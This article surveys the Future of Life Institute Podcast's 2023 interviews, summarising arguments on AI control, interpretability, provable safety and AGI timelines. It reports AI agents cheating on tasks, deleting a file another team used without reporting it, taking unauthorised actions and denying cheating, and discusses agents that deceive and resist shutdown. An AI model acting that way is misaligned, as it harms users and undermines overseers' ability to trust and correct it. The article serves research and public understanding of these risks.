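# The Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2023

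## The podcast, its host and its 2023 episodes

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is an interview programme about how powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect humanity's prospects. Its producer, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns on risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The physicist Max Tegmark is its president. According to FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025), the institute spent about $16.3 million in 2023, including nearly $10 million on grants, and had an income of about $625,000. An endowment funded partly by a 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin covered the difference.

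In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, FLI published an open letter, the "pause letter", asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it. FLI's podcast released 33 interviews that year, and its guests often discussed a question on which FLI had publicly taken a side.

Some terms recur throughout the year's episodes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly any cognitive task a person can. Guests set the threshold for AGI differently. Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, defined AGI at the start of a January interview and in April discussed whether the term is useful at all. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.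 Compute is the processing power needed to train or run models, and compute governance would regulate AI by monitoring, restricting or allocating the chips that supply it. Takeoff is the transition from AI that can do a modest share of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it.

The programme has run since 2015. Ariel Conn presented it for several years before handing over to Lucas Perry, a change Kumar (2019) announced in *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter*. Perry already hosted a separate FLI series on alignment, and Conn was then making a third, on climate change. The Future of Life Institute catalogue lists 55 episodes for 2019, more than for any other year. The podcast released an interview with Daniela and Dario Amodei about their company Anthropic on 4 March 2022, then published nothing for seven months. It resumed on 6 October, and the Future of Life Institute (2022) ran the headline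 "The FLI Podcast is back!" in its *FLI October 2022 Newsletter*.

Gus Docker hosted 30 of the podcast's 33 interviews in 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Gus Docker* page, he studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and has been active in Effective Altruism Denmark, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The institute claims that the podcast has more than 10,000 active listeners but does not explain how it counted them.

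### The year's run

From 5 January to 11 May a new interview appeared every Thursday, 19 in all. They featured eight guests, most of whom appeared two or three weeks in a row. Leahy had three consecutive episodes in January and February and two more in April. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, also had three. For both guests, the third episode was a "lightning round" of short questions on topics such as aliens, education, ageing and the settlement of Mars.

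Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures programme, presented the first two episodes in place of Docker. She interviewed Sean Ekins about AI in drug discovery. Ekins had reversed a drug-discovery algorithm to look for harmful molecules and arrived at VX, an extremely toxic nerve agent.

After 11 May, episodes became less frequent and much longer. The Future of Life Institute's episode list has 14 interviews for the rest of the year, from 26 May to 14 December, about one every two weeks with a month's gap in the summer. They averaged 1 hour 54 minutes, compared with 56 minutes for the first 19, and only the July interview with Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of progress, was shorter than 1 hour 40 minutes. In total, the later interviews run for about 26½ hours, compared with 17½ for the earlier ones. The later interviews also had more guests, 13 compared with eight, because only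 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, appeared twice.

Nathan Labenz guest-hosted one of the 14 episodes, the 6 July interview with FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Labenz presents his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, and had been Docker's guest in May. The Tallinn interview was probably a repeat from Labenz's show. *Connor Leahy on AGI, GPT-4, and Cognitive Emulation w/ FLI Podcast*, the page for a Docker interview that The Cognitive Revolution re-aired, refers to Tallinn as the guest on that show's sixteenth episode. The same page calls the FLI podcast "excellent", but praise from a partner is weak evidence of how the wider public received it.

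Between 5 September and 17 October the feed also carried "Imagine a World", a separate eight-part series hosted by Guillaume Riesen. It covered the winning entries in a contest that FLI had held the year before, in which teams described a peaceful and more equal world in 2045. The first-prize winner, Mako Yass of New Zealand, imagined tests that would reveal an AI system's intentions before its release. A team of seven academics proposed that a single central AGI govern the whole planet. In "Hall of Mirrors", a darker third-place entry, people keep AGI away from practical affairs, while narrower systems divide them into media bubbles, leaving them unable to agree on what is real. Each episode description includes a notice that FLI does not endorse the ideas. These episodes are about fiction, and the counts below leave them out. Together with Docker's interviews, they brought the total to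 12 episodes in under seven weeks.

### Episodes and events

The table lists five events from 2023 and the interviews that followed them. The right-hand column is based on FLI's descriptions and chapter lists, so it would not include passing remarks from the interviews.

| Event | Next interview | First 2023 interview with the event in its description or chapters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4, 14 March | 16 March, Liv Boeree on harmful competition | 23 March, Boeree again (9 days) |
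| Pause letter, bearing the date 22 March | 30 March, Lennart Heim on chips, data and algorithms | 6 July, Tallinn (over three months) |
| Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, 30 May | 8 June, Hendrycks on evolution and AI | None |
| Summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, 1–2 November | 3 November, Hendrycks on catastrophic risks | 17 November, Mark Brakel (15 days) |
| OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, 17 November | 1 December, Darren McKee on uncontrollable AI | None |

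The podcast responded most quickly to GPT-4. Boeree, a former professional poker player, discussed it nine days after its release. The first quarter of an hour of Leahy's 13 April episode was about the model, and on 4 May Labenz described "red teaming" it, or deliberately probing it for dangerous behaviour.

The pause letter seems to have become public about a week after its printed date, since Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, linked to it on a discussion forum early on 29 March. Heim's two episodes came out on 30 March and 6 April, and the second dealt with monitoring and restricting compute, which a government would need to do to enforce a pause. Neither episode's description mentions the letter, but FLI's newsletters linked the podcast to it. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, announced the letter and an interview with Boeree in the same issue, and the next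 issue from the Future of Life Institute promoted Docker's conversations with Heim and Leahy along with a policy brief for regulators. Yet the first episode devoted to the pause came on 6 July, with a visiting host, and it probably came from another source. The show had already raised the idea on 26 January, two months before the letter, when one chapter of Leahy's interview covered whether AI development could be slowed down.

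The omission of the extinction statement is odder still. The single-sentence statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Hendrycks, whose centre had issued it, was the next guest, but the chapters listed for the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans* cover competition between companies, deception by AI systems and the theory of evolution. FLI gives no recording dates, and Docker may have taped the interview before the statement came out on 30 May. Timing could also explain the November episode, *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which FLI released the day after the Bletchley summit closed and which opens with Hendrycks's role as an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company.

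Brakel's interview, released two weeks later, began with 12 minutes on the summit. It came out on the day OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so it almost certainly didn't cover the dismissal. The descriptions of the year's last two episodes don't mention it.

### Did the show turn toward frontier AI?

In the summer of 2023, the podcast seemed to be a programme about frontier AI. To help show whether this focus was new that year, the table below sorts the interviews by main subject, starting with the relaunch in October 2022. "AI in general" covers capabilities, safety, economic effects and governance. "AI in one field" covers drug discovery and weapons. The episode of 23 March is in the earlier group because the letter was not yet public.

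| Period | Interviews | AI in general | AI in one field | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October to 29 December 2022 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 January to 23 March 2023 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 30 March to 14 December 2023 | 21 | 17 | 1 | 3 |

The share of interviews on AI in general rose from 31 per cent in late 2022 to 42 per cent in early 2023, before the letter, and 81 per cent after it. Counting episodes exaggerates the change at the time of the letter, because two of the five "other" interviews in early 2023 were the lightning rounds with Leahy and Nanda, whom Docker had invited to talk about AI. The rise is more gradual when counted by guest. Three of seven guests discussed AI in general in late 2022, three of five before the letter and 13 of 17 after it.

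The podcast's interest in AI predated ChatGPT. According to the Future of Life Institute's episode list, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed her forecast for the arrival of transformative AI in an episode dated 27 October 2022, a month before the chatbot's release. The economist Robin Hanson discussed how to measure AI progress in November, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute talked about ChatGPT on 15 December. The show was already moving toward AI, and during 2023 it dropped most other subjects.

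Eleven of the 33 interviews fall outside the main group. Three were about AI in a single field, two with Ekins and one in December with Frank Sauer on autonomous weapons. Tobias Baumann had two episodes in March on suffering risks, the possibility that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Boeree's first interview was about "Moloch", a nickname for competition that leaves all the competitors worse off. Maryanna Saenko explained venture capital, Johannes Ackva discussed climate policy, and Crawford discussed the history of progress. The rest are the lightning rounds. Several of the eleven are borderline. Crawford spent more than 20 minutes on AI risk, Baumann discussed whether machines could feel, and the venture capital episode has a chapter on AI. Of the interviews with chapter lists, only Ackva's has nothing on AI.

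The change reduced coverage of nuclear war the most. Five of the 13 interviews in late 2022 were about nuclear weapons, including two on AI's place in nuclear systems, but none of the 33 in 2023 was mainly about them. FLI itself remained interested in the subject. In 2023 it funded research on the effects of nuclear war and gave its annual award to the makers of two films about it. The podcast returned to the subject on 6 January 2024.

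### The guests

The podcast interviewed 21 guests in 2023. Three had direct ties to FLI: Tallinn sits on its board, Brakel is its director of policy, and Steve Omohundro had written a paper on provably safe AI with Tegmark. All three appeared in July or later. The episode descriptions give Brakel's post and name Tegmark as Omohundro's co-author. Tallinn's does not mention any position at FLI, though it lists a chapter about the institute. FLI also gave Hendrycks's centre $22,000 in 2023, a very small part of its grants.

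Three in 21 is not many for an organisation's own podcast, and the narrow range of opinion matters more. Crawford came closest to doubting the alarm, in chapters on safety as a part of progress and on insurance and bug bounties (rewards for finding faults) as answers to AI risk. Otherwise, doubts about the danger or about regulation mostly came up for guests to answer. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that advanced AI cannot be controlled, went through objections to AI safety, and Robert Trager and Brakel each dealt with objections to governing AI. The page for the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk* lists a chapter on types of scepticism, after one on how Carlsmith came to believe in the risk. An able guest can put an opponent's case fairly, but no guest was there to argue that case as their own.

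Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was saying publicly that fears of extinction were misplaced, but no machine-learning researcher who shared that view appeared on the podcast. Docker did not try a debate either. *Archive for July, 2023* (Aaronson, 2023) describes a round table on another podcast with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Aaronson and Marcus sometimes sided against Yudkowsky, but the alliances shifted. Aaronson remarked that even there, all three accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong.

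No employees of the leading laboratories appeared either. Earlier hosts had interviewed Anthropic's founders and a safety researcher at DeepMind, but in 2023 the nearest equivalents were Leahy, who ran a smaller company; Tallinn, who had invested in AI firms; and Hendrycks, who advised xAI.

The podcast also did not interview critics in 2023 who put present harms first, such as discrimination, surveillance and the power of large technology companies. FLI knew their work. The newsletter that promoted Heim and Leahy also covered the annual report of the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with the power of those companies. In its report on 2023, FLI credits part of the podcast's growth to guests such as Sneha Revanur, a youth activist and "AI ethics voice". But Revanur's episode, which disputes the divide between AI ethics and AI safety, came out on 16 February 2024.

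## Whether advanced AI can be controlled

Dan Hendrycks and Roman Yampolskiy gave general reasons to expect that people will lose control of advanced AI. Hendrycks pointed to competition, and Yampolskiy to the limits of what people can understand. Darren McKee, whose book *Uncontrollable* explains the danger to general readers, appeared in December. Neel Nanda, Connor Leahy and Steve Omohundro were each working on a technical way to keep AI under control.

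### Competition as natural selection

The argument of Hendrycks's June episode comes from a paper. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the idea that natural selection does not depend on genes. It acts on any population that meets three conditions, which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: members of the population differ. Hendrycks expects many AI systems instead of a single dominant one, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them.
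- Retention: each generation resembles the one before. Developers copy and modify existing models, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse designs and data that worked well.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. A useful AI system will spread, but so will one that only appears useful, or one that its owner cannot easily switch off because daily operations depend on it.

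Competition between companies influences which AI agents spread. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its own agents not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agents may rarely break the law, but they can do so when it is profitable, so on average they do better. Other companies then copy them or lose business. Competition also reduces human oversight. A company that has checked its AI's work for months without finding a mistake can save money by no longer checking, which puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will tend to deceive people, seek power and protect themselves from shutdown.

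Hendrycks calls these traits selfish, meaning that they lead an agent to spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish by this definition too, so the term covers much behaviour that is far from catastrophic.

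Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks argues in lecture slides, also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that the usual causes of cooperation would not protect people. Animals return favours when they can expect to gain from future dealings, but a sufficiently advanced AI would gain little from dealing with humans. Animals help relatives because relatives carry much of the same information, and AI systems would share very little with humans. Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete other groups, but AI systems might cooperate with one another and exclude humans.

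The slides also contrast this view with an older one, in which any error in a single AI system's objective leads to sudden doom. Hendrycks treats misalignment as a matter of degree that grows with competition and variation. In his view, some misalignment is inevitable, but reducing competitive pressure also reduces the danger. The paper's remedies include constraints on what agents may do and institutions that reward cooperation.

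The argument's weak point is that Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Web browsers meet them, according to the paper, and competition between browsers mostly gave people faster and more secure ones. Selection favours deception only where buyers, testers and regulators cannot tell a useful system from one that only seems useful. Hendrycks expects making this distinction to become harder as AI systems become more knowledgeable than the people judging them. He may be right, but that depends on how well people can inspect AI, which the three conditions do not establish.

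Hendrycks returned in November to discuss a broader list of dangers, which he and his co-authors had published in June. According to the Future of Life Institute chapter list, the episode covers four sources of catastrophe. The first is malicious use, with chapters on bioengineering and on preventing autocracy. The second is races between companies and between militaries, which push each side to take risks it would otherwise avoid. About 20 minutes go to the third, careless organisations, where an accident could happen without ill will. The longest part, about 35 minutes, is on rogue AI, including systems whose goals drift over time or that deceive their operators.

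The evolutionary argument connects AI races to rogue AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps engineers build more intelligent but less understandable successors. By Hendrycks's definition, this AI has behaved selfishly because it has reduced human control. Solving the control problem would still leave malicious use, another risk on Hendrycks's list, because an AI that obeyed its user perfectly would make a terrorist more dangerous.

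### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, an AI more capable than any human in every field. Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety* (2023) has a ten-minute chapter on "impossibility results". He had discussed several of these with the podcast's previous host in Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), which lists the papers behind them.

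Any explanation of a very complex AI decision that is short enough for a person to follow would leave something out. Verification is also limited, because the person or program that checks an AI system must itself be checked, and so must the next checker, so the result is never certain.

His paper *Unpredictability of AI* argues by contradiction that no person can always predict exactly what a superintelligence will do. A person who could do so would be able to make the same choice as the system in every decision, and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

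A novice cannot predict a chess champion's moves but can be very confident that the champion will win. Similarly, the users of an AI system do not need to foresee all its actions if they can be sure that none will cross certain lines. Yampolskiy's arguments rule out complete prediction, complete explanation and absolute certainty, but they rule out safe use only if safety requires one of those things. He thinks it does, because a superintelligence would make an enormous number of decisions and a single bad one might be irreversible.

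The podcast episode spends its first 15 minutes on objections, and Yampolskiy has answered the common ones in many other places. When people suggest switching off a dangerous system, he replies that nobody can switch off a computer virus or Bitcoin, and that a more intelligent system would have anticipated the attempt. Others expect small accidents to give enough warning, but he thinks accidents work more like a vaccine, because people survive them and carry on with less fear. When critics object that he has not proved disaster will happen, he answers that the burden of proof is on the developers, who have never shown that the control problem has a solution.

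Roman Yampolskiy's position has hardly changed. Discussing general superintelligence in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he says he does not "see a good outcome long-term for humanity". More recently, The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods* introduced him as a researcher who considers controllable superintelligence a misguided goal.

### Technical ways to keep control

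Nanda works in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a neural network has learned. Developers can see every number in a network and every calculation it performs, but training sets those numbers automatically, and nobody knows beforehand what procedure will result. Researchers look for "features", which are properties of the input that the network detects, such as whether a word is a noun, and "circuits", which are the parts of the network that carry out a particular computation.

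In his first episode, *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* (February 2023), Nanda used the host's name to explain one circuit. If "Gus Docker" has appeared in an article and "Gus" comes up again, the circuit finds the earlier "Gus" and makes the word that followed it, "Docker", more likely to come next. The model's score for "Docker" is a sum of contributions from its parts, so researchers can locate the circuit by calculating which parts contributed most. They can also change some of the numbers inside the model and observe the effect.

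In another example, Nanda studied a small network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 7 plus 8 makes 3 on a 12-hour clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. Nanda was able to work out the network's unfamiliar method, which treated each number as a rotation around a circle. To add 7 and 8, it turned seven twelfths of the way round, then eight twelfths more, and ended at three twelfths.

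A deceptive AI might behave exactly like an honest one until it had enough power to stop pretending, so tests of behaviour before then could not tell the two apart. But they would be running different algorithms, and a researcher who could read those algorithms might see the difference. Reading the algorithms could also help researchers check whether a new alignment technique had made a model more honest or only better at appearing honest.

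Nanda thought that many researchers working for months would have some chance of noticing deception in a model like GPT-3, but could not do so reliably. He hoped that a model's goals would be located in a few identifiable places, and admitted that the field might so far have studied only the convenient cases. He worried most that large models might contain no tidy algorithms, only "a massive soup of statistical correlations" that nobody could interpret.

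Leahy wanted to avoid that problem by building a different kind of system. *Cognitive Emulation*, which his company Conjecture published in February 2023, proposes "predictably boundable systems" as a more achievable goal than a fully aligned AGI. These systems would imitate the way people reason, without copying the brain. Developers would break a task into steps like those a person might take and make each step small enough to inspect. An AI that designed a bridge this way would leave a chain of reasoning for an engineer to check, and would have no abilities beyond those the steps gave it. Cognitive emulation would also minimize what Conjecture calls "magic", powerful processing that nobody can explain, which is the subject of an 11-minute chapter in the April episode, *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation*.

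The difficulty is that the steps would probably still use language models, which are full of "magic", meaning computation that people don't understand. Conjecture's later account of *Cognitive Emulation* recommends using them "sparingly" and for specific, predictable tasks. It is also hard to stop at the right level of intelligence. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), another interview with Leahy, raised the question of how feasible it is to build an AI as intelligent as a human but no smarter.

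Outsiders could not judge the plan in detail because Conjecture withheld most of the technical side, citing the race among other developers. One commenter objected that the plan would have an impact only if Conjecture was "extraordinarily successful", since other laboratories could not add it to their own systems. Hendrycks's argument suggests a similar problem, that a company that deliberately limits its AI has to find customers who prefer its AI to a rival's unlimited one.

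In *Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro (2023) called existing alignment methods very important but too "soft" to provide "hard" guarantees of safety. Under his proposal, people would first write down in a formal language what an AI system may do. The AI would then have to supply a mathematical proof that each program or action it proposed met those rules. A small, simple program would check the proof line by line, and tamper-proof hardware would carry out only actions that passed.

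The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check, like the solution to a sudoku. The AI could be dishonest and far more intelligent than its users, because a false proof would fail the check. People would not need to predict its behaviour or understand its reasoning, so the scheme avoids two of Yampolskiy's limits. His point that the checker itself must be checked still applies, but the checker is a small program, which engineers can examine much more thoroughly than a large neural network.

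The main weakness is in the rules, because a proof applies to a formal description of the world, which may leave out something important. Engineers might prove that a robot arm never moves beyond a marked area, but if their model had no visitors, the proof would not protect a visitor who stepped inside that area. Broader ideas such as "harm" are much harder to define. Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023) has chapters on whether safety can be formalised and on provable safety in the real world, but together they take up less than eight minutes of an interview that lasts more than an hour and a half.

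### What should change one's mind

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, said on the podcast in June 2023 that he and others became more worried each time they tried an impressive new AI system, even when they had expected such a system to arrive. He argued that this is a mistake, because if you expect an event to happen and can foresee that it will make you more worried, you should be more worried now.

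Under probability theory, a consistent person's present estimate of a risk equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The chance of their estimate ever rising to X times its present level is therefore at most 1 in X. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent must think there is at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever putting it at 10 per cent. If the chance were higher, those cases alone would put the average above 1 per cent.

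Carlsmith asked sceptics to imagine a "GPT-7" that could solve Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, and to consider how they would then feel about AI risk. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Someone in 2023 who gave such an event a 20 per cent chance, and thought it would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 10 per cent, should already have put that chance at 2 per cent or more.

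The rule makes a person's beliefs consistent, but it does not settle how worrying a mathematical proof should be. Docker asked why better capabilities should count as evidence of danger, and whether a run of powerful models without disasters should be reassuring. Carlsmith answered that the danger had always lain beyond some threshold of capability, so safety below it showed little. This could make the theory hard to disprove, and the episode has a chapter on whether AI risk is falsifiable. But Carlsmith said he could be reassured by great progress in understanding and controlling AI systems, or if the old arguments for concern proved unsound. The rule also applies to reassuring evidence, so anyone who confidently expects such progress should already be less worried.

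### Evidence since 2023

Most of these guests accepted that companies would compete to build advanced AI and that people would only partly understand it. They disagreed on whether reliable control is possible under those conditions. The evidence since then is mixed, and it least supports the hope that people will fully understand advanced AI.

Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has changed his approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now picks problems that bear directly on making AGI safe and measures its progress by experiment. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on a case at Anthropic in which simply adjusting a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. According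 to an 80,000 Hours interviewer's summary of his newer view, Nanda still finds the field very useful but warns against treating it as a "silver bullet".

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but now favoured research likely to help with safety within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text had been more successful. Anthropic uses these tools in monitors for its working systems, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Two leading teams therefore no longer focus mainly on Nanda's most ambitious goal, but his more modest one, some chance of catching deception, is now part of ordinary safety work.

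Lindsey also gave a reason for urgency that bears on Leahy's proposal for AI whose steps people could inspect. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The most capable systems are becoming harder to inspect, as Leahy feared.

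Hendrycks's prediction that competition favours deceptive agents can also be tested. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

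Two of the companies competing hardest have produced the agents that cheat least, perhaps because customers dislike agents that delete their files. A simple version of Hendrycks's argument would not predict this. But the test covers only cheating that Gray Swan can detect, and Hendrycks's concern is that competition will favour agents that do not get caught. If the 0.8 per cent rate held in everyday use, an agent that carried out 1,000 tasks a day would still cheat about eight times a day.

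Tests in other settings were less encouraging. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In August, Stokel-Walker described in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* how agents took unauthorised actions online during another British evaluation. The tasks differ too much from Gray Swan's to show a trend, but the results show that agents from the companies with the best scores still misbehave and that models' own accounts of what they did are unreliable.

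Omohundro's proposal has gained the most from recent progress, at least in part. His 2023 episode has a chapter on whether AI can "do proofs for us". In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The next month Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central question in the theory of computation, also with Lean versions. AI can now write very difficult proofs that a simple program can check, as the proposal requires. Software is benefiting too. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists research under the heading that language models are making formal verification "feasible at a much larger scale".

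In each of these cases, however, people had already stated precisely what needed proving. Mathematicians wrote down the local smoothing conjecture 35 years before OpenAI's models proved it. Programmers can specify that software must never read another user's files. Nobody has written an equally precise statement of what it means for an AI to run a company or a laboratory without harming anyone, and improvements in theorem proving do not provide one.

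## How fast AI would advance and change the economy

Connor Leahy gave Docker a forecast for AGI on 19 January 2023, in Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023). He called it his "joke timeline", though his reasons were more serious than the name. He put the chance of AGI at 30 per cent within four or five years, 50 per cent by 2030 or 2035, and 99 per cent by 2100. If it had not arrived by then, he said, something like a nuclear war must have happened. He also gave a 1 per cent chance that AGI already existed and nobody had noticed.

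### Leahy's reasons for a short timeline

Leahy had two definitions of AGI. Under the weaker one, an AGI can learn any task to at least human level with a reasonable amount of compute and effort. He thought GPT-3, a 2020 model, arguably met it already. For the forecast he used a stronger definition, an AI that "has the thing that humans have that chimps don't". By that definition, AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is not an AGI, but a system that came across the protein problem and invented AlphaFold to solve it would be.

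The comparison with chimpanzees also explains why Leahy expected sudden progress. A human brain is largely a bigger chimp brain, and he thought the decisive difference was culture, because people can pass on and improve ideas within one lifetime. In his account, which he admitted was speculative, anatomically modern humans made simple stone tools for some 70,000 years with little change. Then, within about 10,000 years, they developed art and new kinds of tools, although their skeletons looked the same. Leahy expected AI to make a similar jump much faster, because it can start with everything people have written down and, as software, can rewrite itself.

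Leahy based his dates on his own mistakes, having repeatedly predicted that some ability would take years and then seen a model achieve it. Around 2019 he shortened his timeline all at once, following the rule that Carlsmith later applied to worry about AI. By 2023 he believed that the hardware for AGI existed and that only "two to five insights" were missing, each about as hard as inventing the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. He thought researchers might find all five in a year, but that it could take longer because science is inefficient.

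Repeated surprises are good evidence that a forecaster has been expecting progress too late, but they don't show by how many years. Leahy also kept his full reasoning to himself, because a list of the insights AI still lacked could help others build AGI, so outsiders can't check how many of them have since been found.

Leahy distrusted the usual ways of measuring progress. He thought benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, mainly helped people agree that a model had crossed some line, and that the scores meant nothing without a theory of how intelligence works. Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as the model grows. Leahy objected that nobody could work out from this single number which abilities a larger model would gain. Some abilities stay near zero and then appear suddenly, and a smooth curve may be the sum of thousands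 of these jumps.

Economic growth was his least favourite measure. Wikipedia is free, so it adds nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), and products that technology makes very cheap make up a shrinking share of it. AI could therefore change a great deal that GDP would not measure.

Docker pointed out that a 25 per cent chance of AGI within five years seemed to be a bet against the stock market. Leahy replied that he had information the market lacked, because he had seen GPT-4 two months before its release. He compared himself to an assistant who finds the chief executive dead in the office, when the share price stays wrong until someone who knows about the death trades on it. He also doubted that markets could price his view, since a trader who correctly predicted that AI would kill everyone could never collect the profit.

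Leahy rejected these measures, each of which leaves something out. Without them, he relied mostly on experiments and what he called "sensible gut feelings", which other people can test only by waiting.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, took an approach that others could check more easily. Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on the AI Triad* (2023) covers three inputs to AI progress: compute, the data a model learns from, and the algorithms that turn both into abilities. Better algorithms can achieve the same result with less compute. The episode has more than 11 minutes on using compute to forecast AI and about five on whether developers will run out of data.

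Compute is the easiest of the three to measure because it is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. If 1,000 chips each perform 100 trillion useful calculations a second for 100 days, the training run uses about 10²⁴ calculations. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim noted that cloud companies cannot see what their customers are running but know how many chips each one uses and for how many hours. Probably fewer than 30 organisations were then using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time.

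Algorithms and data are files that anyone can copy. Researchers measure progress in algorithms by comparing how much compute old and new methods need for the same result, but by 2023 the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their latest methods. The number of words in a data set is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to how much a model will learn from them.

Heim said that compute had been doubling every six months but warned that this might not last. Five years at that rate would multiply compute about 1,000 times. Using the trend to predict when AGI will arrive also requires an estimate of how much compute AGI needs, which Leahy thought no theory could supply.

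### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, made such an estimate anyway. His report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), assumes as a central case that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ calculations with the algorithms of the early 2020s, about a trillion times as many as the training run in the example above. Better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed, so Davidson uses a measure called "effective compute", in which halving the calculations an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

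The total requirement mostly determines when AGI arrives. The speed of takeoff depends on a second estimate, the gap in compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's central estimate is a factor of 10,000, so the 20 per cent AI would need 10³² calculations. Takeoff lasts as long as developers take to multiply effective compute by 10,000.

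If compute grew fourfold a year, as Heim estimates, and algorithms did not improve, the 10,000-fold increase would take about 6.6 years. Better algorithms shorten that time, and AI shortens it further by doing some of the research. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that by the time AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, it may already do 40 or 50 per cent of the tasks in AI research. If effective compute then grew 10-fold in the first year, 20-fold in the second and 50-fold in the third, it would grow 10,000-fold in total, and takeoff would last three years. These yearly rates are only illustrations. Davidson's model calculates them from investment, chip supply and research effort. In his report, he puts the chance of takeoff lasting less than three years at about 50 per cent, less than one year at 25 per cent, and less than ten years at 80 per cent.

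The size of the gap is very uncertain, but an error in it would change the time needed to cross it less than one might expect. At the same growth rates, a 100-fold gap would take a little under two years to cross. A million-fold gap would take a little over four years, if growth stayed at 50 times a year after the third year.

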